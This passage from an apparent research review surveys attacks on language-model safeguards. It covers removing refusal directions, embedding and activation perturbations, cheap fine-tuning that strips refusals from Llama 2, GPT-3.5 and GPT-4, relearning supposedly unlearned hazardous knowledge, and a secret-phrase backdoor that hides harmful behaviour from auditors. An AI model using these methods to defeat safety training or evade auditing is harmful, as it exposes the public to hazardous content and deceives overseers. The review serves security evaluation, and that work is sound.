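Perpendicular directions can still depend on each other. When Wollschläger and colleagues removed one, the activation along another also fell in later layers, because those layers combine information from many directions. They therefore added a penalty for this interaction and searched again. This produced several directions that barely affected each other, though each new one was less effective than the last. In Gemma 2 2B, removing four or more of them together worked better than removing the averaged direction,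 which suggests that refusal in that model has several partly separate mechanisms. The search may have missed others, because all the directions were optimised towards the same sample replies, which came from a model with the averaged direction removed or added.

In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) measured how many directions an attacker needs to control refusal. They compared sets of one, two, three and five directions in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B, and counted a result as a success only if the reply was also coherent. For refusals that come from safety training, one direction worked nearly as well as five, and different ways of calculating it gave different directions that worked about equally well. Even five directions did not reliably control refusals that followed an instruction to refuse everything, including harmless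 questions.

A model may also refuse because a request is incomplete or asks for something it can't do. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, calculated separate directions for eleven categories of refusal in three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. The cosine similarity between directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, was typically 0.4 to 0.6. Adding any of the directions made the model refuse more requests, both harmful and harmless. The choice of direction mainly affected the wording of the refusals, which were moral objections with one direction, for instance, and short expressions of confusion with another.

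Removing directions gave less uniform results. On a pool of harmful requests that the models normally refuse, removing the direction for a single category usually reversed fewer than 20% of the refusals. Removing a direction averaged over examples from all eleven categories reversed 69.5 to 87.1%, depending on the model. Joad and colleagues conclude that the categories share a common core. They also report that removing the general safety direction almost eliminated safety refusals, but this is hard to reconcile with the pooled test, where removing it reversed only 1.8 to 14.1% of refusals.

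Most of this work is compatible with the 2024 result. Removing one well-chosen direction can switch off most safety refusals, but other directions can do the same, and some kinds of refusal depend on more than that direction. A successful removal therefore locates one place where an attacker can control refusal, but the model may also represent refusal elsewhere. Piras, Pintor and colleagues (2026), in *Latent-space Attacks for Refusal Evasion in Language Models*, interpret direction removal as the smallest change that makes a linear classifier of refused and answered prompts uncertain. They report higher success rates on 15 models from an attack based on this interpretation.

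### Optimised attacks on refusals

Embedding attacks also predate most of this research. In *Soft Prompt Threats*, Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024) attacked Llama 2, Vicuna, Mistral and LlamaGuard, four open models with about 7 billion parameters each. They placed extra vectors after a harmful request and optimised them until the model began its reply by agreeing to help. They set no limit on the length of the vectors.

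With separate vectors for each request, the attack succeeded on every request for three of the models and on at least 99.4% for Vicuna. These figures come from a lenient test, which counted a request as a success if any reply during the optimisation contained none of a list of typical refusal phrases. When Schwinn and colleagues counted only the first reply that began with the target words, the rate in one case fell from 100% to 68.5%.

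In a harder test, Schwinn and colleagues optimised a single set of vectors for all requests on a quarter of their dataset and tested it on the rest. The attack succeeded on 93.6% of the unseen requests, compared with 88.8% for a Llama 2 model that they had fine-tuned to remove its refusals. It also needed less memory and reached the fine-tuned model's success rate in fewer steps. The comparison used only one fine-tuning set-up on a different dataset, so it doesn't establish that embedding attacks are stronger in general.

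Two other measurements suggest that the successful replies weren't just nonsense. Replies produced under attack were more predictable as text than normal replies, and a separate classifier rated them significantly more toxic in three of the four models. Still, optimising the attack for an agreeable opening might lead a model to make up the rest of its reply, and Schwinn and colleagues did not check for this.

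### When the perturbation supplies the answer

An attacker who optimises for a complete answer instead of an opening can make a model output text that it could not have learned in training. *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations* (Fort, 2023) showed this with small models of 33 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Fort gave each model a context of random tokens, chose another random sequence as the target, and optimised a change to the activations just after the embedding layer until the model's most likely continuation matched the target exactly. Nothing in the weights could help predict a random target, so all the information about it had to come from the perturbation.

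The longest sequence that the attack could dictate with a 50% success rate followed a simple rule:

*t*<sub>max</sub> = *κa* / *n*

Here *a* is the number of token positions the attacker controls, *n* is the number of contexts in which the same perturbation must work, each with its own target, and *κ* is a constant for each model. Measured values of *κ* ranged from about 24 to 128. In a 1.4-billion-parameter model with *κ* near 119, changing the activations at one position could determine about 119 tokens in one context, or about 15 tokens in each of eight contexts. Replacing real tokens gave far less control. In a 70-million-parameter model, Fort had to replace about eight tokens to determine one output token, but could do the same by changing only about 1/24 of one position's activations.

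A perturbation optimised separately for each multiple-choice question therefore can't show whether an unlearned model knows the answer.

Using the same perturbation for every question is only a partial remedy, because one perturbation might still store many answers. If Fort's rule held for many more contexts than the eight he tried, one position in his 1.4-billion-parameter model could store a chosen token for each of about 119 questions. A soft prompt of 32 vectors could store about 3,800 tokens, more than the number of questions in WMDP-Bio. The score therefore has to be measured on questions that weren't used in the optimisation. The perturbation can't contain the answers to those questions unless they overlap in content with the ones that were used.

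| Attack | What the attacker supplies | Gradients | Can it contain the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal of an averaged direction | Harmful and harmless requests | No | No, since the data contains no answers |
| Removal of an optimised direction | Requests with sample answers and refusals | Yes | Hardly, since one direction serves every request |
| Shared embedding attack, tested on unseen questions | Requests with target openings | Yes | No, unless the questions overlap |
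| Separate perturbation for each question | The exact target text | Yes | Yes, up to about 100 tokens per position in small models |

Schwinn and colleagues attacked a version of Llama 2 that other researchers had fine-tuned to forget the Harry Potter books. On 55 short-answer questions they wrote, the original model answered 34.5% correctly and the unlearned model 3.6%. Their best attack, which used a single vector shared by all the questions, raised the unlearned model's score to 30.9%. When they optimised on a quarter of the questions and tested on the rest, the best score was 28.6%. The drop was small, so the attack had not simply memorised answers. The response openings it was optimised to produce did not contain the answers either.

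The comparison with the original model favours the attack, because the original model had one attempt at each question, while the attack counted as successful if any of several replies contained the right keyword. Sampling 100 replies per question from the unlearned model, without changing its activations, gave a success rate of 27.8%, nearly as high as the attack's. The knowledge was evidently still accessible, but the embedding attack recovered little more of it than repeated sampling did. Some of the correct keywords may also be lucky guesses, which testing on unseen questions can't rule out.

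A second experiment ruled out prior knowledge by using TOFU, a dataset of invented facts. Schwinn and colleagues trained Llama 2 on these facts, then made it unlearn them with two different methods. The unlearned models' replies had a word-overlap score of 0.26 to 0.28 with the correct answers, on a scale from 0 to 1. Under a shared attack, the score rose to as much as 0.52 on unseen questions. The attack can't have supplied the missing facts, because its target opening was the same few words for every question and contained no facts. However, word overlap is a loose measure, because a reply can share many words with the correct answer and still get the fact wrong.

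### What a failed attack leaves open

An attack can fail because of how the tester ran it rather than because the safeguard is strong. Arditi and colleagues' edit had a success rate of only 4.4% on Llama 2 70B with its default system prompt, but it worked on most requests without that prompt. Testing only with the prompt would have suggested that the model's refusals were hard to remove. The choice of direction matters as much. Joad and colleagues found that no direction for a single category reversed more than 14.1% of refusals in Gemma 2 9B, but the mixed direction reversed 81.1%. Wollschläger and colleagues found that most averaged directions in many models, especially those of the Qwen 2.5 family, had side effects too large for a useful attack. Their gradient search could limit those side effects and choose the layer freely.

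Optimised attacks can also fail because the optimisation went badly. Schwinn and colleagues found that their shared vectors were less effective at the end of a run than earlier. Giving the attack more freedom also sometimes made it less effective. On the Harry Potter questions, twenty shared vectors recovered 25.5% of the answers, while one vector recovered 30.9%, and vectors optimised separately for each question recovered less than shared ones. Schwinn and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, in which the attack gets better at producing the target opening but not at drawing out the answer.

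If a latent-space attack fails to recover knowledge from an unlearned model, the knowledge may still be in the weights, in a form that no change to the activations at the attacked layer brings out.

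## Experiments that fine-tune weights

In October and November 2023, four research teams reported that a small amount of fine-tuning removes most refusals from chat models. Developers had used far more training to produce those refusals. Meta, for instance, used about 100,000 safety examples for Llama 2-Chat, and one of the teams undid their effect by fine-tuning on 100 examples. Later studies examined why so little training is enough, why even harmless data weakens refusals, and whether fine-tuning can also bring back knowledge that unlearning was meant to remove.

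### The 2023 demonstrations

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Shadow Alignment*, fine-tuned eight open chat models from five organisations, with 7 or 13 billion parameters. They used 100 harmful questions with compliant answers and at most one hour on one GPU. To make the test harder, they left illegal activity, hate speech and malware out of the training data, then asked 200 questions on those three topics. The original models gave prohibited answers to 0–25.5% of the questions, and the fine-tuned models to 98.0–99.5%. The training data was in English, but the fine-tuned 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 also answered 98.5% of the questions in Chinese and 92.5% in French. Fine-tuning changed average scores on six tests of general ability by −1.0 to +2.6 percentage points.

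Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, showed that an attacker doesn't need the weights by attacking GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. GPT-4 rated the models' replies to 330 harmful instructions for harmfulness, from 1 to 5. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples cost less than $0.20 and raised the share of replies rated 5 from 1.8% to 88.8%. In Llama 2-Chat 7B, ten examples raised the share from 0.3% to 50.0%, and fifty raised it to 80.3%. Training the models to take on an unconditionally obedient persona, using ten examples with no harmful content, raised the share from 0% to as much as 87.3% in GPT-3.5 Turbo and 72.1% in Llama 2.

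Larger models were no harder to attack. In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) fine-tuned the model on one GPU for less than $200, including the cost of generating the training data. The original 70-billion-parameter model refused 744 of 783 harmful requests, and the fine-tuned one refused 5. When they added 103 requests about copyright, a topic missing from the training data, the refusal rate rose only to 1.9%. The model's MMLU score went from 62% to 63%. They also tried a simple prompt attack on a different set of requests. The original Llama 2-Chat models still refused 35 to 55% of the time, but the fine-tuned 7- and 70-billion-parameter models refused nothing.

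Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Removing RLHF Protections in GPT-4 via Fine-Tuning*, then fine-tuned GPT-4, the most capable model of the time, on 340 examples with answers written by a weaker model. The original GPT-4 gave useful answers to 4 of 59 prohibited requests, most of them borderline, such as one for an article promoting gambling. The fine-tuned version answered 56 of the 59. Its MMLU score fell only from 82.0% to 81.3%, so learning from a weaker model's answers did not reduce GPT-4 to that model's level. Of 16 more complex and potentially more dangerous requests, the fine-tuned model answered 10 directly and the other 6 only after further manipulation in conversation.

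| Study | Model | Harmful examples | Reported cost | What counts as success | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Llama 2-Chat 13B | 100 | One GPU-hour | A prohibited answer | 0.0% | 99.5% |
| Qi and colleagues | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 10 | Under $0.20 | The highest harm rating | 1.8% | 88.8% |
| Lermen and colleagues | Llama 2-Chat 70B | Not published | Under $200 | Any reply that isn't a refusal | 5.0% | 99.4% |
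| Zhan and colleagues | GPT-4 | 340 | Under $245 | Useful harmful content, even with a warning | 6.8% | 94.9% |

The success rates come from different tests, so comparing them doesn't show which models resisted the attacks better. The costs aren't comparable either, because the $0.20 is only OpenAI's charge for fine-tuning, while about $180 of the $245 is for writing, answering and filtering the requests. The rest of the $245 is a guess at the price of fine-tuning GPT-4, which OpenAI did not yet offer as a regular service.

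Computing costs soon fell further. *Badllama 3* (2024) reported that removing safety training took hundreds of GPU hours in 2022, tens of hours in 2023 and minutes in 2024. It reported costs of less than $0.50 for Llama 3 8B and less than $2.50 for Llama 3 70B. Direction removal on a 70-billion-parameter model cost less than $5 in the same year, so price was no longer a reason for someone with the weights to prefer one attack over the other.

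### Damage from harmless data

Qi and colleagues also fine-tuned models on ordinary datasets, as a well-meaning customer might. After one pass through Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions and answers, the share of replies with the highest harm rating rose from 5.5% to 31.8% in GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% in Llama 2-Chat 7B. Fine-tuning on Dolly, a similar dataset, raised the share from 4.5% to 23.9% in GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.6% to 12.1% in Llama 2-Chat 7B. Requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning were consistently among those where safety declined most.

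Qi and colleagues suggested that training on new data might make the model forget its refusals, or that training it to be helpful might work against its training to be harmless. Adding examples of refusals to the data should counter both effects. When they added 250 such examples to Alpaca, the rate in GPT-3.5 Turbo fell from 31.8% to 21.8%, but with 1,000 it was 22.1%, still four times the rate before fine-tuning. They expected some gap to remain, because the original model had gone through more elaborate safety training than imitating a few refusals.

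A simpler explanation is that supposedly harmless datasets contain some harmful examples. *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost* (2024) tested this with LLaVA, a model that takes both images and text. Retraining it without the unsafe examples restored only some of its safety, so contamination explains only part of the damage. The experiments also suggest that LoRA is especially sensitive to a few bad examples. It produced less safe models than full fine-tuning on the original data, but the two methods gave similar results on the cleaned data.

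The effect has persisted in newer models, though its strength varies. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, found that entirely benign examples could weaken the safeguards of instruction-tuned models. The success of the fine-tuning attacks they compared depended heavily on the model and did not rise steadily with model size. Harmless-looking data can also pass a provider's screening. In *Exploiting Novel GPT-4 APIs* (2023), fine-tuning on such data raised GPT-4's average harm rating from 1.07 to 4.6 out of 5.

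### Refusals in the first few tokens

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) proposes a common cause for the damage from harmful and harmless data, which is that safety training mostly changes how a reply begins. Llama 2-Chat 7B began its reply with one of two stock refusal phrases for 96.1% of harmful instructions. A model that has started to refuse will usually keep refusing, even without safety training. When the researchers forced the base version of Llama 2 7B to begin with a refusal phrase, its rate of harmful replies dropped from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase.

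To measure how far safety training reaches into a reply, they compared the safety-trained model with its base version at each position of a harmful answer:

*D*<sub>*k*</sub> = Σ<sub>*v*</sub> *p*<sub>safe</sub>(*v*) log(*p*<sub>safe</sub>(*v*) / *p*<sub>base</sub>(*v*))

The sum runs over every token *v* in the vocabulary. Each *p* is the probability that a model gives to *v* as the *k*-th token, given the request and the first *k* − 1 tokens of the answer. *D*<sub>*k*</sub> is zero if the models make the same prediction and grows as their predictions diverge. In both the Llama and Gemma models, *D*<sub>*k*</sub> was much larger for the first few tokens than for later ones. Once a harmful answer has started, the safety-trained model continues it much as the base model would.

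The probability of a harmful answer is a product:

*P*(answer) = *P*(opening) × *P*(rest | opening)

Suppose a base model produces a compliant opening with probability 0.5 and then completes the answer with probability 0.9, so that *P*(answer) = 0.45. If safety training reduces only the probability of the opening, to 0.001, *P*(answer) drops to 0.0009 and the model looks safe. But restoring the probability of the opening to 0.5 is enough to bring *P*(answer) back to 0.45.

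Fine-tuning on harmful answers changes this factor fastest. The loss for each token is −log *p*, and its derivative with respect to the score that the model gives the correct token is −(1 − *p*). The size of this derivative is 0.999 at *p* = 0.001 and 0.1 at *p* = 0.9, so tokens to which the model assigns low probability produce the largest corrections. Qi and colleagues measured the same pattern in Llama 2-Chat 7B, where the gradients were largest and the model's predictions changed most at the first few positions. Two steps of fine-tuning on harmful examples raised the attack success rate from 1.5% to 22.4%, four steps to 76.4% and six steps to 87.9%.

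Because these measurements show only a correlation, Qi and colleagues also modified the fine-tuning loss to strongly discourage changes to the first five tokens while leaving later ones almost free. Fine-tuning Llama 2-Chat on the same harmful examples then gave an attack success rate of 4.6%, compared with 88.9% under the ordinary loss. The rate fell from 79.5% to 8.1% for the obedient-persona attack, and from 23.4% to 3.2% for fine-tuning on harmless data for summarising conversations, a task the model still learned nearly as well. This is good evidence that changes to the opening cause much of the damage. The modified loss works as a safeguard only where the provider controls the training, because anyone with the weights can use the ordinary loss.

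### Limits of the shallow account

Qi and colleagues trained Llama 2-Chat to return to a refusal after the first part of a harmful answer. This made it more resistant to prefilling, in which the attacker writes the start of the reply. With five prefilled tokens, the attack success rate fell from 42.1% to 2.8%. The new model also lost less safety under benign fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on harmful examples still broke it, although in several cases the success rate was lower than for the original model. This suggests that fine-tuning attacks do more than change the opening of the reply.

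The damage from harmless data also varies more than the account predicts. Ordinary fine-tuning on the summarising data raised the success rate to 23.4% in Llama 2-Chat but only from 1.8% to 2.0% in Gemma 1.1 7B, although both model families showed shallow alignment in the 2024 measurements. Fine-tuning on school mathematics problems raised the rate in Llama 2-Chat only from 1.5% to 3.3%. A shallow safeguard may make such damage possible, but the data and the rest of the model affect whether it occurs.

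Later research supports a weaker version of the account. *No, of Course I Can!* (2025) found that attacks with harmless data typically change the first several tokens of a response, and that having an aligned model write the opening blocks them. It also found that other fine-tuning attacks get past this defence. The depth of a safeguard also depends on how developers train it. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) changed the order of training in three models and measured how strongly they suppressed unsafe tokens. Between positions 20 and 100, average suppression was 9.0 on the paper's scale, compared with 3.3 under a standard method. The models trained in the new order also resisted prefilling better.

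A model's activations can indicate that an answer is harmful even late in the answer, while the model is still writing it. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn partway through a reply and examined the activations there. A linear classifier could use these activations to distinguish harmful from harmless text, and this became easier as the reply got longer. The activations at the reply's own tokens gave a much weaker signal. So a small difference between the outputs of the safety-trained and base models late in a reply may mean only that information about harm has little effect on the next token, not that the information is missing.

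Different attacks also act on different parts of the refusal process. *No Two Devils Alike* (2024) divides this process into three stages: recognising that an instruction is harmful, producing an initial refusing tone, and completing the refusal. It compares two attacks on Llama 2-Chat 7B, fine-tuning on explicitly harmful examples and fine-tuning on the obedient persona, and finds that they work through different mechanisms. Two models with similar attack success rates can therefore have different internal damage, which their final replies don't reveal. The shallow account mainly concerns the second stage and doesn't explain damage to harm recognition, which direction-removal experiments also separate from refusal itself. The study covers only one model and two attacks, so it can't establish how general these differences are.

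### Bringing back unlearned knowledge

Attacks on refusal usually train the model on the behaviour the attacker wants. The equivalent attack on unlearning would be uninformative, because a model trained on the missing facts would learn them again. Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, therefore fine-tuned unlearned models on text related to the removed knowledge but without the answers to the test questions. They call this benign relearning.

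In one experiment, Hu and colleagues had models unlearn the hazardous biology and cybersecurity material of the WMDP benchmark. Their main unlearning method was gradient ascent, which reverses ordinary training by changing the weights to make the hazardous text less likely. For relearning, they trained on general background based on public articles. They tested the models on 70 benchmark questions without the answer choices, and a language model scored the replies from 1 to 10. The average score was 1.27 after unlearning and 6.2 after relearning. When they used LoRA to unlearn, three unlearning methods lowered the original model's score of 5.92 to between 1.00 and 1.67, and relearning raised it to between 5.08 and 5.20.

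These scores may overstate how much knowledge fine-tuning recovered. The grader judged how relevant and useful a reply looked, and a fluent answer with wrong details can still score well. Gradient ascent can also leave a model writing broken sentences, so part of the improvement may come from restored fluency. The Harry Potter experiments had a clearer target, the name Hermione Granger. Hu and colleagues made Llama 2 7B unlearn a set of texts about the books, then fine-tuned it on passages from those texts that never mentioned her. The model produced her name again in more than 70% of tests after light unlearning, but less often after more thorough unlearning.

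A smaller experiment used lists of common first names to test how a missing word could return. Llama 2 7B memorised lists containing the pair "Anthony Mark", then unlearned them until it never produced the pair. The relearning data stopped at "Anthony" and never included "Mark". Even so, as "Anthony" became more likely again, "Mark" became more likely to follow it. When the original lists had seven repetitions of the pair, the longest relearning run restored it in 100% of tests. The rate was 23% with three repetitions and zero with one.

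The explanation is similar to the one for shallow refusals. Unlearning lowers the probability of each token in the forgotten text, but it can leave intact the association between one part of the text and the next. Training the model on the first part then makes the second part accessible again. Because the fine-tuning data contained nothing that pointed to "Mark", this result is the study's best evidence that relearning can recover a memory instead of teaching it anew.

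Studies disagree about what makes relearning data effective. In the same experiment, gibberish restored the pair in 9% of tests, lists of English female names in 20%, and the original list fragments in 100%. Hu and colleagues conclude that closely related text works best. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) finds only a limited role for shared topics and attributes most of the effect to shared sentence structure. One of Hu and colleagues' results fits this explanation, because Japanese text that ended in the key name, "Anthony", did no better than gibberish. An evaluator's attack can therefore fail because its sentences have the wrong form, even if the text is on the right topic.

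The unlearning method also matters. After unlearning with RMU, which disturbs activations on hazardous text, relearning easily restored the model's multiple-choice answers, but Hu and colleagues couldn't get the model to complete sentences with the removed knowledge. A recovered multiple-choice score therefore doesn't establish that a model can explain the subject again. Relearning worked much better when they knew which layer RMU had altered. The wider literature still suggests that unlearning suppresses knowledge rather than deleting it. Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, reviewed three families of unlearning methods and found none that makes a model equivalent to one retrained without the data.

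### What the training data may have taught

A successful fine-tuning attack sets an upper limit on the money and data needed to undo a safeguard. If $0.20 and ten examples are enough, an attacker needs no more than that, apart from the work of preparing the data. This limit holds even if nobody knows how the attack works. The attack's success alone does not establish whether the model already had the capability.

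In the refusal experiments, the fine-tuned models must have drawn most of the content of their answers from knowledge they already had. Ten training examples can't contain the answers to 330 instructions, and Yang and colleagues tested topics that their training data left out. However, the harm ratings don't show that this content was correct. A model may also learn to write confident answers about subjects it knows little about, which a grader could mistake for a recovered capability.

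Relearning experiments are less conclusive because their training data is deliberately related to the test. General background in biology may help a model work out an answer that the text doesn't state. The test with an invented pairing of names largely avoids this problem, but the test on hazardous knowledge doesn't. A stricter control would fine-tune a model that never had the knowledge on the same text. Later experiments do this with capabilities that the researchers planted or withheld.

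The measured effect of fine-tuning can also depend on how harmful the model's answers were beforehand. Qi and colleagues (2023) reported an average harm rating of 1.13 out of 5 for GPT-3.5 before fine-tuning, while *Exploiting Novel GPT-4 APIs*, which used a different set of requests, reported 4.33. Ten harmful examples raised the rating by 3.62 points in the first study but by only 0.52 points, to 4.85, in the second, because the model was already answering most requests.

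Low scores after fine-tuning can be just as misleading. More training doesn't always make an attack stronger. In Hu and colleagues' tests on invented authors, prolonged relearning recovered fewer of the missing book titles. An attacker can also hide the effect of fine-tuning. Qi and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a secret phrase. The share of replies with the highest harm rating was 4.2% without the phrase and 63.3% with it, so an auditor who didn't know the phrase would have found a model that seemed nearly as safe as the original.

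## Benchmarks that run both attacks on the same models

Most tampering studies test one kind of attack on their own choice of models, requests and judge, so comparing their success rates can't establish whether latent-space or fine-tuning attacks are stronger. Three projects have run both kinds of attack on the same models. In each, at least one tampering attack undid most of the safeguards. Which kind worked better depended on the safeguard and on how much effort the researchers put into tuning each attack.

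### Direction removal on unlearned models

Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, attacked three versions of Zephyr-7B that scored close to chance on WMDP-Bio. One was the published RMU model. They trained another with negative preference optimisation (NPO), which makes unwanted answers less likely. The third, included for comparison, had ordinary safety training that used direct preference optimisation (DPO) to favour refusals over correct answers, but only on the hazardous subjects. Because WMDP-Bio scores only the answer letters, it could still detect hazardous knowledge in a model that refused in conversation.

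Łucki and colleagues count unlearning as a failure if at least one attack recovers substantial accuracy without supplying the removed knowledge. The attack must either leave the weights unchanged or train them on data with little or no information about the removed subject.

They adapted direction removal to this problem. Arditi and colleagues had contrasted harmful requests with harmless ones in a single model, but Łucki and colleagues contrasted two models on the same hazardous questions. At each layer *l* they calculated

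*r*<sub>*l*</sub> ∝ mean *h*<sub>*l*</sub>(unlearned model) − mean *h*<sub>*l*</sub>(original model)

and removed that layer's direction whenever the unlearned model ran. The original Zephyr-7B scored 64.4% on WMDP-Bio, and the protected versions scored as follows:

| Attack | RMU | NPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| Direction removal | 64.7% | 45.1% | 50.7% |
| Fine-tuning on 5 hazardous texts | 62.4% | 47.4% | 57.3% |
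| Fine-tuning on 10 harmless texts | 61.6% | 52.7% | 57.0% |
| Pruning | 54.0% | 40.4% | 50.4% |
| Adversarial prefix | 53.9% | 46.0% | 49.0% |

On the RMU model, direction removal restored all the lost accuracy (64.7%) and fine-tuning nearly all of it (62.4%), a gap that could be chance on a test of 1,273 questions. Fine-tuning did better on the other two models. It also left general ability intact, whereas direction removal lowered the MMLU score of the NPO model from 52.1% to 45.6% and that of the DPO model from 49.7% to 46.7%. Direction removal probably matched fine-tuning only on the RMU model because RMU pushes activations on hazardous text towards one fixed vector, so removing one direction per layer cancels most of its effect. NPO and DPO train the model's outputs, and nothing in their losses confines the change to a single direction.

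The harmless texts are the better evidence that the knowledge was still in the weights. They came from a collection that doesn't overlap with the hazardous one, so ten of them could hardly have taught the model the answers. Fine-tuning on a thousand of them restored all three models to full accuracy.

Direction removal also shows that RMU can leave knowledge in a model even when the correct answers can't be read from its activations. Li and colleagues had found that probes couldn't read the answers from an unlearned model's activations. Łucki and colleagues got a similar result when they converted the RMU model's activations at each layer directly into scores for the answer letters, and even the best layer gave only 31.8%. But the same weights gave 64.7% once the attack had removed the disturbance.

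This attack compares the unlearned model with the original, but someone who already has the original has no reason to attack the unlearned copy. Łucki and colleagues reply that fine-tuning can produce a substitute for the original, and they also developed a version of the attack that doesn't need the original. Needing the original matters little to developers testing their own unlearning, because they have both models.

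The prompt attack in the table revises another early result. Li and colleagues had searched for adversarial prompts against an unlearned model for 2,500 steps without success. Łucki and colleagues searched instead for a prefix that keeps the model from recognising the hazardous subject. A prefix optimised on six questions raised the RMU model's score to 53.9% on the whole test. A suitable prompt therefore existed, and the earlier search failed to find one because of how it was set up.

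However, recovering a model's test score doesn't always make the model usable again. Some prefixes got the RMU model to converse about the test questions again, but its replies were often wrong and overconfident. The highest-scoring prefixes didn't necessarily restore conversation.

### Eleven attacks on 65 unlearned models

Three models are too few for general conclusions about unlearning methods. Che and colleagues attacked 65 models, each in eleven ways. They made 64 of these by applying eight unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and saving eight versions of the model during each. Other researchers had published the remaining one.

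Five of the attacks changed only the prompt. Two of these used gradients to search for adversarial tokens, one searched for tokens that read as plausible text, one had another language model write and improve the prompt, and one was a prompt that the researchers wrote by hand. The other six were tampering attacks:

- an embedding attack
- a perturbation of activations at an early layer
- pruning of the least important weights
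- benign fine-tuning with LoRA on encyclopaedia articles
- fine-tuning with LoRA on biology papers
- fine-tuning of all weights on biology papers

Each latent-space attack applied a single perturbation of limited size to a fixed line of text before every question. Che and colleagues optimised the perturbation on 64 multiple-choice questions excluded from the test. The fine-tuning attacks trained the models on running text that contained no questions in the test's format. The biology papers in that text came from either the hazardous or the harmless part of the WMDP training material.

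To choose the best version from each method, Che and colleagues calculated an unlearning score:

score = (fall in WMDP-Bio accuracy − fall in general ability) / (original WMDP-Bio accuracy − 0.25)

A score of 1 means that the model does no better than guessing on hazardous biology and has lost no general ability. General ability is a weighted average of a conversation test, which counts for half, and two multiple-choice tests, which count for a quarter each. Representation rerouting, which trains a model to redirect its activations on hazardous text, lowered WMDP-Bio accuracy from 0.70 to 0.26 and general ability by 0.01. Its score is therefore (0.44 − 0.01) / 0.45, or 0.96, the highest of the eight.

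The table gives the results for the chosen version from each method. The conversation score runs from 0 to 1.

| Unlearning method | WMDP-Bio, no attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack | Conversation score before attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| Representation rerouting | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| Erasure of language memory (ELM) | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
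| PullBack & proJect | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.64 | 0.78 |
| RMU | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.68 |
| Representation noising | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| RMU with latent adversarial training | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Gradient difference | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.67 | 0.13 |
| TAR | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.12 |

An attack's strength is easier to judge as a share of the accuracy that unlearning had removed:

share recovered = (accuracy after attack − accuracy before attack) / (original accuracy − accuracy before attack)

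For representation rerouting, the best prompt attack recovered (0.28 − 0.26) / (0.70 − 0.26) = 0.02 / 0.44, or about 5%. The best tampering attack recovered 0.40 / 0.44, or about 91%. An evaluator who used only the five prompt attacks would have rated this model the most successful case of unlearning in the set, with hardly any hidden knowledge. For ELM, which trains a model to write like someone who doesn't know the subject, the shares were 30% and 102%. The ranking of the safeguards depends on the kind of attack. RMU did worse than representation rerouting against prompt attacks but better against tampering, which recovered only 70%.

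TAR, a defence that simulates fine-tuning attacks during training, was the only method that tampering barely affected. But its conversation score was 0.12, close to the 0.1 that Che and colleagues give for random output. The model could hardly write fluent text, so its resistance has little practical value. They also report that one of nine fine-tuning runs raised TAR's accuracy by more than 10 percentage points, but the largest increase in their table is 8 points.

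The first row of results partly tests whether the attacks add new knowledge to a model. Prompts raised the original model's accuracy by five points and tampering raised it by one, so the attacks added little to a model with intact knowledge. They could still have added knowledge to the unlearned models, since the original model already had whatever the hazardous papers could have added. The strongest evidence that they didn't is that a single step of fine-tuning on 64 harmless biology texts raised accuracy by more than 25 points for six of the eight unlearning methods.

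### Latent-space attacks against fine-tuning

The tampering column gives only the best result of the six attacks and doesn't separate changes to activations from changes to weights. Che and colleagues also chart each attack individually, and fine-tuning was the most effective at restoring the lost knowledge. The latent-space attacks did worse even though they were trained on questions in the test's format.

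This comparison favors fine-tuning in some ways. Che and colleagues tried nine fine-tuning configurations, and taking the best of nine gives fine-tuning an advantage over an attack tried once. They also limited the length of the latent-space perturbations, which makes a successful attack more informative but less likely. Their two latent-space attacks did not include direction removal, which did as well as fine-tuning on Łucki and colleagues' RMU model.

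In a smaller experiment, Che and colleagues attacked nine models: Llama-3-8B-Instruct, seven versions with further safety training, and an uncensored version trained to answer everything. The latent-space attacks and harmful fine-tuning used the same kind of data, examples of compliant answers. The attacks increased harmful replies from every safety-trained model, and fine-tuning was again especially effective. Fine-tuning beat the best of the five prompt attacks on every model except the uncensored one, which had few refusals left to remove. A commercial prompt attack that works over several turns of conversation was also among the strongest, and tampering with activations or weights was not generally more effective.

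Che and colleagues use the same runs to test whether tampering predicts how a model will fail under new prompts. This requires correlating results across models rather than comparing scores.

### What each attack costs

Che and colleagues also measured the computation needed to build each attack by counting forward passes, which run the model on some text, and backward passes, which calculate gradients.

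| Attack | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|
| Token search with gradients | 2,560–25,600 | 10–50 |
| Automated prompt search without gradients | 630–1,920 | 0 |
| Embedding attack or perturbation at an early layer | 600 | 600 |
| Pruning | 224 | 0 |
| Fine-tuning | 1–16 | 1–16 |

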